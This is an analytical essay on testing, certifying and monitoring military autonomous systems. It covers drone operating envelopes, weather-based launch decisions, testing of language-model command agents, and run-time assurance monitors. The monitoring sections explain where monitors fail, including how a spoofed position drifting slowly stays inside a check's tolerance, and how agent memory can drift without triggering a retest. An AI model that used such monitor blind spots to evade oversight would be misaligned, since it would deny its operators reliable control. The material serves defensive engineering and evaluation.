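A system may be ready for some tasks long before others. In *task-based certification*, testers judge whether the system can perform a mission task in realistic scenarios, rather than checking technical requirements one by one. The Department of Defense compares this to the way human operators gain qualifications in stages. A drone might first receive a certificate to follow a route and flag vehicles by day, and later one to do so at night. Testers withhold certificates for tasks where they have too little evidence. They break complex tasks into smaller ones and set measures such as accuracy and time to completion, sometimes using human performance as the benchmark. The department acknowledges in its guidebook that judging tasks that involve complex decisions remains partly subjective.

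Certificates of this kind suit delegation rules only if they also state the conditions under which they apply. A certificate to "flag vehicles" that leaves out range and haze would allow the detector in the example to operate in conditions where it fails most of the time.

To judge when a system will be ready for the next task, testers can draw a *performance growth curve*, which plots failures, losses of control or wrong decisions over test time. One common form assumes that each doubling of test hours multiplies total failures by the same factor. If a drone has 20 failures in its first 100 hours and 30 in its first 200, the factor is 1.5, and the curve predicts 45 by 400 hours. The failure rate is falling, and testers can use the curve to estimate when it will be low enough.

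The Department of Defense cautions that most such models do not account for changes in the environment. If testers move from summer to winter at 200 hours, failures may rise even though the drone has improved. Similarly, a run of easy trials can make an unchanged drone look better.

### Describing the design domain as a probability model

How often a system will succeed over a whole campaign depends on how often each condition arises, so a commander cannot work it out from a formula for each condition alone. Wiesbrock gives the example of software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will measure 94 per cent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures will measure 86 per cent. With the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, the figure is 90.7 per cent.

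Wiesbrock therefore proposes adding probabilities to the ODD. Engineers start with an *ontology*, a formal description of the objects in the domain, their properties and the relations between them. This divides the domain into classes of situation, such as a red signal far down the track on the left. The engineers then state how often each property occurs and how properties depend on one another, such as summer usually being warmer than winter. An algorithm calculates the probability of every class, so nobody has to fill in an enormous table by hand. The engineers keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. Testers then draw cases at random according to these probabilities. Pairwise selection would give rare and common situations similar weight, so its results would not show how often the system will fail in use.

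Testers can use the same model to re-weight old results. At 1,000 m, the vehicle detector described above succeeds 95 per cent of the time in clear air and 82 per cent in haze. Testers who ran half their trials in haze would report a success rate of just under 89 per cent. For a region with haze one day in five, re-weighting raises that to just over 92 per cent. Wiesbrock notes that re-weighting also changes the statistical significance of the results. Re-weighting cannot provide results for a class of conditions in which there were no trials.

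The higher average meets the 90 per cent requirement, but a crew that launches in haze still gets 82 per cent. Wiesbrock discusses a more troubling case, in which an obstacle detector on a train misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people and still passes on average. He proposes calculating the result separately for each group. Testers of an operating envelope should likewise report results separately for each region of conditions, and use the average only to forecast results over many missions.

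Wiesbrock's worked example is automatic trains. A railway can count its signals and keep weather records, and its signals are not designed to deceive the train. A military planner can estimate how often haze or snow will occur in much the same way, but netting and jamming have no stable frequency because the enemy decides when to use them. It therefore seems better to use probabilities for natural conditions and to give separate results for each possible enemy action.

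### Testing agents in command and control

The Pentagon's guidebook covers systems that act physically, but not decision aids such as software that proposes plans to a commander. Yet in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously. These agents are programs, built on language models, that pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and remember earlier work.

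*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO documents. It finds that these depend on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. One is that testers can sort behaviour into classes and try an example from each. In the paper's example, one of an agent's proposals moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and another moves the main force's screening unit an hour before the main force attacks. Both reassign one unit, so a simple classification groups them together, and a tester may try only the harmless one.

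The 59-trial calculation also assumes that repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process. An agent's early choices affect its later ones, and what it remembers from one trial may change the next. Testers can reset its memory before each trial, but the system they test then differs from the one that has been running at headquarters for a month.

Richard and colleagues conclude that testing cannot currently support broad claims about such systems, though it may support narrower ones. They propose a *bounded mission envelope*, in which commanders trust the agent only for a defined role, such as advising or planning, under stated assumptions. As in the car industry, testers would state the conditions of use, draw test scenarios from them, and claim to have covered only those conditions. They would also judge the steps the agent took as well as its final answer, measure how much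 its plans vary between runs, and set rules that software can check before the agent takes a serious action.

The paper raises a serious objection to its own proposal, which is that commanders operate in a contested space that is hard to specify in advance. Engineers can list weather, road types and speeds for a car, but a commander's opponent may feed the agent false reports or act in ways that no scenario includes.

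The objection is stronger against a list of situations than against a list of permitted actions. A headquarters cannot list everything an enemy might do, but it can decide that an agent may propose supply movements and may not reassign combat units. The envelope for such an agent should probably depend more on limits to its role than on a description of the battlefield. Those limits don't make its advice good, however. Richard and colleagues also inferred their findings from documents and a dozen interviews, without testing any agents, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

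### Assurance cases and retesting after updates

An *assurance case* sets out developers' claims about a system, the evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. For the vehicle detector, the claim might be that it recognises at least 90 per cent of vehicles within 830 m in haze. The evidence would be the trial results and the fitted formula. The argument would have to explain why the haze and trucks on a test range are enough like those the unit will meet. The Department of Defense advises developers to break large claims into smaller ones and to record possible *defeaters*, facts that would undermine a claim. One defeater would be that the same six trucks appeared in every trial. The department's guidebook accepts weaker evidence for a system with a validated run-time assurance monitor. It also says that it is hard to calculate how much confidence the whole case deserves.

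Richard and colleagues see the argument as the weak part of the case for AI agents. A programme can complete every required test and file every result without showing that the system will behave in the field as it did in testing.

An update can invalidate the argument even if the old test results are sound. For ordinary software, the Department of Defense recommends keeping safety-critical code, such as flight control, separate from the rest. Testers can then check changes to noncritical code lightly and save full testing for the critical parts. The effects of retraining a learned model are harder to contain because retraining can change any of the model's parameters. An update that improves accuracy in fog may reduce it at dusk.

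A sensible first step is to run the old and new models on the same stored images. If the old model gets 940 out of 1,000 right and the new one 950, the gain of ten may consist of 40 corrected errors and 30 new ones. If most of the new errors are at dusk, the envelope has probably shrunk at dusk, and testers would need to repeat the simulated search and the live trials near its old edge. Trials of the drone's range and radio link remain valid as long as the update does not affect power use or communications.

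Some systems change without an update. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that keeps learning in service and, after getting stuck on fallen branches, starts to avoid all brown surfaces. AI agents can change similarly because they accumulate memories. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent that maintains a picture of activity at sea passes its own guesses along with real observations from one watch to the next. Its software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested system, running a sample of live inputs through it, and comparing its behaviour with that of the system in use. They also want test evidence to have defined expiry conditions and someone responsible for it.

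A change of mission can also make old tests irrelevant. The US military designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. An autonomous system may have no crew to work out a new technique, so testers would have to find out whether the system can do the new job.

### Rare failures, new tactics and untested places

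A fault that appears once in 1,000 missions has only a 6 per cent chance of showing up in 59 trials, yet a force that flies 10,000 missions should expect to meet it about ten times. Live trials cannot verify very high standards. Wiesbrock uses the example of a train that detects 99.9999 per cent of people on the track. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 3 million trials without a miss. The Department of Defense acknowledges that many of the most serious failures are very rare and that complete testing before deployment is often impossible. It recommends that testing continue in service, with performance logs and teams that try to make the system fail. This may catch a rare fault before it causes harm, but sometimes the fault will be found only after the first accident.

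Trials also include only the enemy tactics that testers know or can imagine. The worst result can matter more than the average, because an enemy will seek out the conditions that produce it. A tank crew who knew the limits of the detector in the example would wait for haze and stay 1,500 m away, where the detector succeeds 38 per cent of the time.

A formula fitted to trials in one place may not hold in another. If every trial takes place on one desert range, the formula has no term for forest, but it will still produce a number when a planner uses it there. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle designed for well-marked American roads that has to drive in the United Kingdom or on roads with no markings. A unit can check the formula at little expense by running a few local trials at points where it predicts success. If it predicts a 97 per cent success rate and three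 of the first ten trials fail, the unit should not rely on the old envelope there, because if the formula were right, that many failures would occur only about three times in a thousand.

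## Planning models: from a weather forecast to a decision to launch

A unit learns its drone's limits from trials and physical calculations. Before each flight, a planner still has to compare those limits with the weather expected along the route and decide whether to launch, wait or cancel.

### Planning one reconnaissance flight

The drone from the earlier wind example, which has an airspeed of 20 m/s and a 30-minute battery, has to photograph a road junction 10 km away. The planner divides the route into legs and lists the forecast wind, cloud base, visibility and temperature for each leg at the time the drone will fly it. Each leg needs its own forecast because the wind may be stronger over a ridge than at the launch site.

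The planner then subtracts the battery reserve and the time spent over the target. If the drone keeps 6 minutes in reserve and spends 3 minutes over the junction, 21 minutes remain for travel. The round-trip formula now gives a wind limit of 9 m/s instead of 13. If cold weather cuts battery life to 24 minutes, only 15 minutes remain for travel, which is too little for the trip even in still air.

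The wind may still turn out stronger than forecast, so the plan needs an *abort point*, the furthest distance from which the drone can get home with its reserve intact. If $T$ is the battery time minus the reserve, $v$ the airspeed and $w$ the wind along the route, that distance is

$$x = \frac{T\,(v^2 - w^2)}{2v}.$$

With $T$ at 24 minutes, the abort point is 11.5 km out in a 9 m/s wind, 9.2 km in 12 m/s and 6.3 km in 15 m/s. In a 12 m/s wind, the drone must therefore turn back 800 m short of the junction, because the flight home from there into the wind would take 19 minutes. With the wind behind it on the way out, the drone would reach the junction in under five minutes with 25 minutes of battery left, so turning back could look needlessly cautious to an operator who can see the junction ahead. It is therefore safer to fix the abort distances before launch. The drone can estimate the wind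 by comparing its airspeed with its ground speed, but the rule works only if it detects a change in the wind in time.

The planner also has to choose what the drone should do if it loses its link. In the earlier example, a drone that stays below a cloud base of 200 m will lose its link behind the ridge, about 6.8 km out. Climbing would restore the link but put the camera in cloud and might ice the wings. Circling would use battery the drone may need for a headwind. Returning at once would abandon the mission because of a gap the planner could predict. For a flight that only takes photographs, the best choice is probably to continue through the expected gap and return if the link has not come back by a set time.

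The fallback also has an operating envelope. If jamming has cut off both the link and satellite navigation, the drone may have to steer home by heading and elapsed time. An error of 2 m/s in the forecast crosswind would put it 1.2 km off course after ten minutes.

### Red, amber and green ratings

The US Army has automated part of this comparison. Its Research Laboratory developed the Integrated Weather Effects Decision Aid (IWEDA) in 1992, and the Army has fielded it since 1997. The software checks the forecast against a list of rules for each weapon system. In one example from *Risk Levels for Rule-Based Weather Decision Aids* (Shirkey, 2009), a helicopter's rating turns amber when the surface wind exceeds 27 knots, which may affect hovering, and red above 30 knots, which prevents take-off and landing. The software shows the results as a coloured table and a map.

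Green means favourable, amber marginal and red unfavourable. *Quantitative Weather Impacts* (Szymber and Jameson, 2013) defines green as a loss of less than 30 per cent of effectiveness and red as a loss of more than 70 per cent. Shirkey puts the boundaries at 25 and 75 per cent, although both cite the same Army field manual. The weather thresholds come from development tests, users' experience, expert opinion and doctrine. A red square may therefore rest on a careful trial or on somebody's estimate, and the colour doesn't show which.

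Szymber and Jameson describe other information that is lost in the colour display. If the red threshold is 40 knots, winds of 40 and 60 knots both appear red. Each square shows only its worst rating, so one broken rule looks the same as five. The rules also carry equal weight whatever the mission, although a blinded camera ruins a reconnaissance flight and may hardly matter to a resupply drone.

Their remedy is a continuous scale. If a 20-knot wind reduces effectiveness by 30 per cent and a 40-knot wind reduces it by 70 per cent, a straight line through the two points gives no loss at 5 knots, a 90 per cent loss at 50 and total loss at 55. The straight line is an assumption, and for visibility it produced a physically impossible threshold that they had to adjust. Their prototype also scores the enemy's systems and subtracts one score from the other, since bad weather can favour the side it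 hurts less.

Shirkey replaced the steps with curves, using a physics model to calculate how far away infrared sensors could detect a vehicle. A typical rule rates sensors red below 1 km visibility, treating detection as impossible, and amber from 1 to 5 km. For a parked tank in ground fog, his curve, averaged over 26 sensors, gives 34 per cent of the clear-air detection range at 1 km visibility and 72 per cent at 5 km. Even at 500 m, which the rule rates red, the range is 21 per cent. He labels the lost range "percent risk", but it isn't a probability of failure, because a drone that can detect the tank at only a third of the usual distance may still succeed by flying closer.

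In *The Next Generation of Weather Impacts Decision Aids*, Shirkey, Brandt and colleagues report that the Army's second generation of aids includes MyWIDA, which rates weather impacts on aircraft, and Automated Impacts Routing, a routing tool. For planning months ahead, when no forecast exists, *Climatological Data Applied in a Rules-Based Tactical Decision Aid* by Zeng and Johnson describes a version that applies the rules to weather records going back to 1948.

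A rating based on a single forecast also doesn't show how likely that forecast is to be wrong. The helicopter is rated amber at a forecast wind of 29 knots, but it would be red if the wind turned out to be 2 knots stronger.

### Ensembles and the cost of waiting

Conventional forecasting models solve the equations of atmospheric motion. Small errors in the starting conditions grow as the calculation proceeds, so forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starts. Together the runs form an *ensemble*, and each run is a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 members. If 8 of them give a wind above the drone's 9 m/s limit, the estimated chance of exceeding it is 16 per cent.

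The *cost-loss rule* turns that chance into a decision. Let $C$ be the cost of delaying the flight, $L$ the cost of losing the drone and $p$ the chance that the weather causes the loss. Launching has an expected cost of $pL$, and waiting costs $C$, so the unit should launch if

$$p < \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a loss costs ten times as much as a delay, the threshold is 10 per cent. The chance of wind above the limit is 16 per cent, but the drone can turn back or use its reserve, so many flights in such wind will end safely. If the unit loses the drone in 30 per cent of flights above the limit, $p$ is 0.16 × 0.30 = 4.8 per cent and the unit should launch. If all of those flights ended in a loss, $p$ would be 16 per cent and the unit should wait.

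The answer would change only if that 30 per cent rose above 62.5 per cent. Sampling error matters less. With 8 of 50 members above the limit, the true chance of exceeding it could plausibly be from 8 to 28 per cent, which gives a risk of loss between about 2.5 and 8.5 per cent. The planner should therefore put more effort into finding out what happens to drones in strong wind than into obtaining more ensemble members. The rule also assumes that waiting carries no risk. If the weather is getting worse, or the enemy is about to leave the junction, $C$ is larger than it looks.

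*A Review of Operational Ensemble Forecasting Efforts* (2021), by members of a US Air Force weather squadron, traces the military use of this rule to 1967. Air Force doctrine tells commanders to weigh the severity of a hazard against its probability, but regulations still had forecasters give single values. A forecaster who reports only "9 m/s" or "within limits" has in effect decided how much risk to accept, without knowing what the mission is worth.

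Forecasters can also misread the probabilities. The Air Force's ensembles gave a separate chance of strong wind for each hour, while warnings covered several hours, so the hourly figures looked too low. If 8 of 50 members exceed the limit in each of three hours, the chance of exceeding it at some point is 16 per cent when the same 8 members do so every hour, but 48 per cent when no member does so more than once. The planner has to count the members that exceed the limit at least once during the flight.

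Ensemble members may also be too similar to one another. According to the Air Force review, an early regional ensemble had too little spread, mainly because of its starting conditions. Eight members out of 50 may then correspond to a true chance well above or below 16 per cent. Szczes (2008), in *Communicating optimized decision input from stochastic turbulence forecasts*, calls this uncertainty about the probability *ambiguity* and argues that military planners should include it in the decision. Smith (2015), writing about energy companies in *Integrating Information, Misinformation and Desire*, is more sceptical. He argues that such forecasts are too informative to ignore but not good enough to act on safely as probabilities. In the drone example, a planner could allow for this by checking whether the decision would stay the same if the 16 per cent were doubled. It would, but only just,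 at 9.6 per cent.

### Choosing a route under a cap on risk

When several routes lead to the junction, the planner can look for the quickest one that keeps the risk below a cap:

$$P(\text{the drone leaves its envelope anywhere on the route}) \le \alpha$$

The commander chooses $\alpha$, the highest acceptable probability of leaving the envelope. If the limit on losses is 10 per cent and 30 per cent of departures from the envelope end in a loss, the cost-loss rule implies a cap of one third (0.10/0.30). A cautious commander might choose 20 per cent.

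Now consider a route with three legs, on which 4, 6 and 8 of the 50 members exceed the wind limit. Treating the legs as independent gives a total risk of

$$1 - 0.92 \times 0.88 \times 0.84 = 32\%.$$

But the legs share the same weather, so if a front arrives earlier than forecast, the wind will be too strong on all of them. If the members that exceed the limit on the first two legs are among the eight that exceed it on the third, the risk for the whole route is 16 per cent. A planner that assumes the legs are independent would reject this route even though it meets the cap.

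The same assumption of independence makes backup plans look safer than they are. Suppose a drone has two possible landing sites, each with a 16 per cent chance of too much wind. Multiplying gives a 2.6 per cent chance that both are unusable. But if the same eight ensemble members bring strong wind to both sites, the chance is 16 per cent and the second site adds no protection. Sending several drones on the same route has the same weakness, because one forecast error can put them all outside their operating envelopes at once.

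Replaying the route through each ensemble member captures much of how the risks on different legs vary together, because each member is a complete weather pattern. Route-search programs usually add up a penalty for each leg, but adding up risks that the legs share can overstate the total. The sum is never smaller than the true total, so a program can use it to find acceptable routes quickly and then test the rejected ones against all the members. Fifty members are too few to show that a route meets a very strict risk cap, because even if the route stays inside the envelope in all of them, a true risk of up to about 6 per cent remains plausible.

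### AI forecasts compared with physics-based ones

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of motion. Most of their training data comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physics model. A trained model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, so a unit without a supercomputer could run one.

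The evidence for AI weather models is strongest for temperature. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler et al., 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's over land in 2022, scoring each on how well its full spread of forecasts matched what happened. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 25 per cent better than ECMWF's ensemble and WeatherGen 17 per cent better. A standard statistical correction improved ECMWF's score by 14 per cent.

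They also found that record temperatures exceeded every member of the raw ECMWF ensemble in 39 to 45 per cent of cases, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. The statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to between 9 and 16 per cent, so a planner who counts members should use corrected forecasts where they exist. The AI models still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

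Wind matters more to a small drone, and the results for wind are mixed. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on record-breaking weather. In forecasts of record winds two days ahead, three of them scored 16 to 19 per cent better than ECMWF's ensemble, and the fourth, a reduced model called GenCast-mini, scored 29 per cent worse. Two of the three better performers scored about 19 per cent worse than ECMWF's ensemble on wind in general. The general score is more relevant to a drone with a wind limit of 9 m/s, because winds of that strength are common.

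The choice of reference data can reverse the ranking of forecast models. All four AI models had better general temperature scores than ECMWF's ensemble when ERA5 was the reference. Against ECMWF's own analysis, three of them scored 43 to 61 per cent worse than the ensemble at two days, while WeatherNext 2, which its developers had tuned on that analysis, scored 31 per cent better.

Model rankings also depend on which errors an evaluation counts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared single forecasts from three AI models and one physics-based model. The AI models tended to miss extremes, while the physics-based model tended to raise false alarms. The physics-based model therefore scored better when the evaluation covered only extremes that occurred, but the AI models generally scored better across all cases. For the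 drone, a missed gale can cost ten times as much as an unnecessary delay, so a unit should weight each type of error by its own costs when comparing models.

Comparing forecasts with weather station measurements gives a better idea of the conditions a drone will meet. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) checked forecasts up to three days ahead against measurements from 12 stations among fjords and mountains. The typical wind error was 2.89 m/s for ECMWF's physics-based model and 2.94 and 2.96 m/s for two AI models, so all three were about equally inaccurate. If the forecast is 7 m/s, an underestimate of that size would put the wind over the drone's limit. All three models also substantially underestimated winds of 10.8 m/s or more. The AI forecasts started from ERA5, a dataset produced after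 the event, so they may do slightly worse in live use.

A finer grid does not remove local errors. *WIND-Bench* (2026), a dataset of American wind measurements, warns that the 3 km physics-based model used in the United States overestimates wind in forests and underestimates extreme wind in mountains. ERA5 has systematic wind errors on coasts and in rough terrain, and AI models trained on it may reproduce these errors.

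These comparisons cover temperature, wind and rain but not fog, which AI models may miss. Many global AI models use a grid of about 25 km, so fog in a valley 2 km wide falls between the grid points. Fog also often forms in calm night air near the ground, which physics-based models handle poorly. Wessel and colleagues found signs of a weaker form of this problem in AI temperature forecasts. A camera or an observer in the valley is probably a better guide for the next hour than either kind of model.

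AI models have a smaller lead where weather stations are sparse. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) applied the same statistical correction to AI and physics-based forecasts of African rainfall. The AI models scored about 5 per cent better at the median location, but ECMWF's ensemble did better in dry, high areas. In India, *MAUSAM* (2025) compared AI forecasts of temperature and wind with readings from 458 stations. The errors were larger than when the forecasts were compared with ERA5, and about twice as large at 15 days.

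AI models also depend on observations for their starting conditions. Nath and colleagues cite growing evidence that AI models lose accuracy at least as steeply as physics-based models when observations become scarcer. This could matter in a war, when weather stations in contested territory may stop reporting. A unit can partly compensate by measuring the wind at its own launch site and correcting the forecasts for any consistent error.

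### Errors in the forecast and in the envelope

A planning model cannot detect a hazard that its inputs leave out. In April 1980, the planners of Operation Eagle Claw, the American attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, did not anticipate dust storms that the satellites of the time could not detect. According to the Air Force review, zero visibility was the main reason the mission failed. A planning model would miss the unfamiliar snow cover in the earlier detector example for the same reason.

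Small errors in the inputs can also combine. Suppose wind speeds across the 50 members in the launch example average 7 m/s, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, which gives the 16 per cent chance of exceeding the 9 m/s limit. If an ageing battery lasts 29 minutes instead of 30, the true limit is about 8 m/s. If local terrain adds 1 m/s to the wind, the true average is 8 m/s. The table keeps the assumption that 30 per cent of exceedances end in a loss.

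| What is true on the day | Chance of exceeding the limit | Chance of loss | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and limit both correct | 16% | 4.8% | Launch |
| Limit is 8 m/s | 31% | 9.3% | Launch |
| Average wind is 8 m/s | 31% | 9.3% | Launch |
| Both errors | 50% | 15% | Wait |

The planner sees 4.8 per cent in all four cases. Software that drafts *courses of action* (candidate plans that assign forces, timing and tasks) would use the same figure in a larger plan. Running more ensemble members would not correct it, because the errors are in the battery figure and the local wind. The unit can find these errors by timing its batteries and comparing forecast winds with those its drones measure in flight.

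## Monitoring: how a system notices that it has left its envelope

A flight planned with a wrong battery figure or a poor wind forecast can still end safely if the drone detects the error in time. The software that detects such errors is called a *monitor*. Some monitors measure conditions such as wind, visibility and navigation quality, and compare them with a limit. Others check whether the sensor data are unlike the data the model was trained on. A third kind predicts whether the drone is about to break a safety limit for any reason, for example by coming too close to an obstacle.

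A drone may need all of them. In the earlier example, nobody had listed snow as a condition, so only a monitor that checks the images could raise an alarm.

### Measuring conditions directly

A direct monitor is usually a short list of rules, such as "turn back if the wind exceeds 9 m/s", so engineers can verify it thoroughly. However, it needs data on every condition in the list. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The researchers specified that the software was for clear daylight, but their data didn't include the weather, so their direct monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude.

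The sensors can also be wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes checks for components that stop sending regular signals and for readings outside a plausible range. These checks are better at catching a broken sensor than a deceived one. A satellite receiver that accepts a false signal may report excellent reception. The drone can compare the satellite position with one calculated from heading, airspeed and time. But if wind can make that estimate drift by 2 m/s, the monitor has to allow a difference of 120 m after a minute, and an enemy who shifts the false position at 1 m/s will stay within that limit.

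### Run-time assurance, step by step

*Run-time assurance* pairs a controller too complex to verify fully with a simpler monitor and backup that engineers can verify. The best-known design, the *Simplex architecture*, began as a way to upgrade industrial and defence software without shutting it down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains why duplicate computers did not solve this problem. If three computers vote on each command, upgrading one has no effect because the other two outvote it, while upgrading two lets a bug in the new software win the vote. Simplex instead lets new software take control for as long as it keeps the machine within safe limits. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members put bugs into its control software.

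Suppose a ground robot is moving at 10 m/s, can brake at 7 m/s² and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. Simplex would work as follows:

1. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes a command, such as driving on at the same speed.
2. The monitor predicts the robot's position and speed 0.1 seconds later.
3. The monitor then checks the *switching condition*, which is whether the backup controller could still stop the robot before the nearest obstacle by braking hard.
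4. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over and brakes.
5. The complex controller regains control once the robot has recovered, for example when it has stopped and the way is clear.

A robot with speed $v$ and braking rate $a$ stops within $v^2/2a$, which is 7.1 m here. It covers another metre in 0.1 seconds, so the backup takes over when the obstacle is less than 8.1 m away.

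A robot that resumes driving as soon as it is back within limits may alternate rapidly between driving and hard braking. Hobbs and colleagues describe two remedies. The backup can stay in control until the robot meets a separate release condition, or the monitor can change each command only as much as needed to keep the robot safe.

For a more complicated vehicle, engineers may not find a formula for the switching condition. The software can then simulate the backup manoeuvre from each predicted position and check that it ends in a state the vehicle can hold, such as standing still or circling. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that with such checks even the backup controller does not have to be proven safe in advance. If the backup fails to produce a safe new plan, the vehicle follows the last plan that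 passed the checks. The complex controller can also be a person, as with the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters.

### What engineers can prove

A state is *recoverable* if the robot can still avoid a collision by braking. The monitor accepts only commands that lead to another recoverable state. When it rejects a command, the backup controller applies the brakes, which keeps the robot in a recoverable state. By induction, a robot that starts in a recoverable state never hits the obstacle, however bad the complex controller is. Engineers can therefore replace the complex controller without repeating the proof.

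The proof holds only if, among other conditions, the monitor and backup run correctly in every control cycle. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects a machine only against faults in the complex controller, so the guarantee does not cover a computer crash that stops all three programs.

Another assumption is that the model of the vehicle is accurate. If the robot above drives onto ice, where it brakes at only 1 m/s², the backup still takes over at 8.1 m and the robot hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Engineers could assume ice at all times, but then a robot that recognises obstacles 30 m away in fog could drive no faster than about 7.6 m/s, even on a dry road.

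Sha and colleagues also assume that the monitor can observe the relevant states, which here include the obstacle's position. If the monitor relies on the same learned detector as the complex controller, both will miss any obstacle that the detector misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception for this reason, noting that copies of a learned component tend to share its faults, while different algorithms or sensors share fewer. On the robot, a simple laser rangefinder could trigger the brakes for any solid object without identifying it.

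The Department of Defense describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, and values it partly because it lets testers try riskier behaviour. It lists extra complexity, computing load and verification work among the drawbacks. It also says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Such a boundary would not help when a detector labels a tractor as a tank, because the drone is still within its limits on speed and distance.

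### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector calculates how far an input lies from the training data and raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold. The simplest detectors measure properties of the input image, such as brightness. Others use the model's internal signals or its final scores.

The tractor from the first section shows why the choice of score matters. Its raw scores of 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car gave "tank, 94 per cent", so a monitor that rejects low percentages would let it through. Suppose a real tank scores 12, 9 and 8. The gaps between the scores are the same, so the percentage is also 94. A method based on the *energy score* instead uses

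$$S = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

which is about 4.1 for the tractor and 12.1 for the tank. A threshold of 8 would separate them. But nothing guarantees that unfamiliar objects will get low raw scores, and some get high ones.

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors for a runway detector on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that were not in the training set. The detector made an error on 20 per cent of the images, under a strict rule for how closely the box it drew had to match the runway. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The second checked the image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. The third compared the detector's internal signals with those from correct detections in training.

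| Monitor | Errors caught | Good results rejected | Rejected images with a real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Catching 48 per cent of errors is useful only if the monitor rejects a smaller share of good results, because rejecting images at random would catch errors and reject good results at the same rate. The first two monitors did little better than random rejection. With all three running, the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20 to 18 per cent. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

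They also added artificial fog to the images. In the heaviest fog, the image-property monitor caught 96 per cent of errors but rejected 94 per cent of good results, even though the detector was still right on 71 per cent of the images. The monitor had correctly detected the fog, but the detector can still be right about an unfamiliar image.

In real weather, a detector can miss many more people while the detections it reports stay about as accurate, as the night results from Mahin and colleagues show. A monitor that examines only those reports would therefore find little wrong. The results measure the detector's own performance, so they do not give a detection or false-alarm rate for a separate monitor.

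### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the drone rarely leaves its envelope. Suppose 1 per cent of video frames are outside the envelope, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 frames, 100 are outside and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 frames that are inside. The share of alarms that are right is

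$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} = 16\%.$$

At ten frames a second, the operator would get a false alarm about every two seconds. For half the alarms to be correct, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, because only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged frames are outside the envelope.

The same monitor's alarms are more often right in marginal weather. If 20 per cent of frames are outside the envelope, 83 per cent of its alarms are correct. An operator who learned to ignore alarms on clear days would therefore ignore them when they are reliable.

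Designers can also require three flagged frames in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. If errors in successive frames were independent, about 99 per cent of these alarms would be right, and the monitor would still catch 86 per cent of three-frame sequences outside the envelope. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a shadow that causes one false flag will often cause two more. The real improvement is therefore smaller, and designers have to measure it on whole video sequences.

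The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on the consequences of each one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because passengers can usually take the stairs. If a drone responds to an alarm by taking another photograph, 495 false alarms may be tolerable, but if it responds by flying home, it will rarely complete a mission.

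### Choosing a fallback

A monitor can detect a problem without indicating what to do about it. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. The vehicle could brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions, and the paper calls choosing and verifying the right fallback "non-trivial".

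Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, suggest that a system that detects something new should first move to a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues name standing still and circling as typical safe states, because a vehicle can keep doing either without hitting anything. In war this is often not enough, because the proof of safety covers only the dangers that engineers wrote into it. A parked robot may satisfy the proof and still be an easy target for artillery.

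| Fallback | Suits | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Worsening weather, with enough battery | The way back is upwind or jammed, or the route reveals the launch site |
| Stop or land | An obstacle close ahead | The vehicle is under fire, blocks a convoy or could fall into enemy hands |
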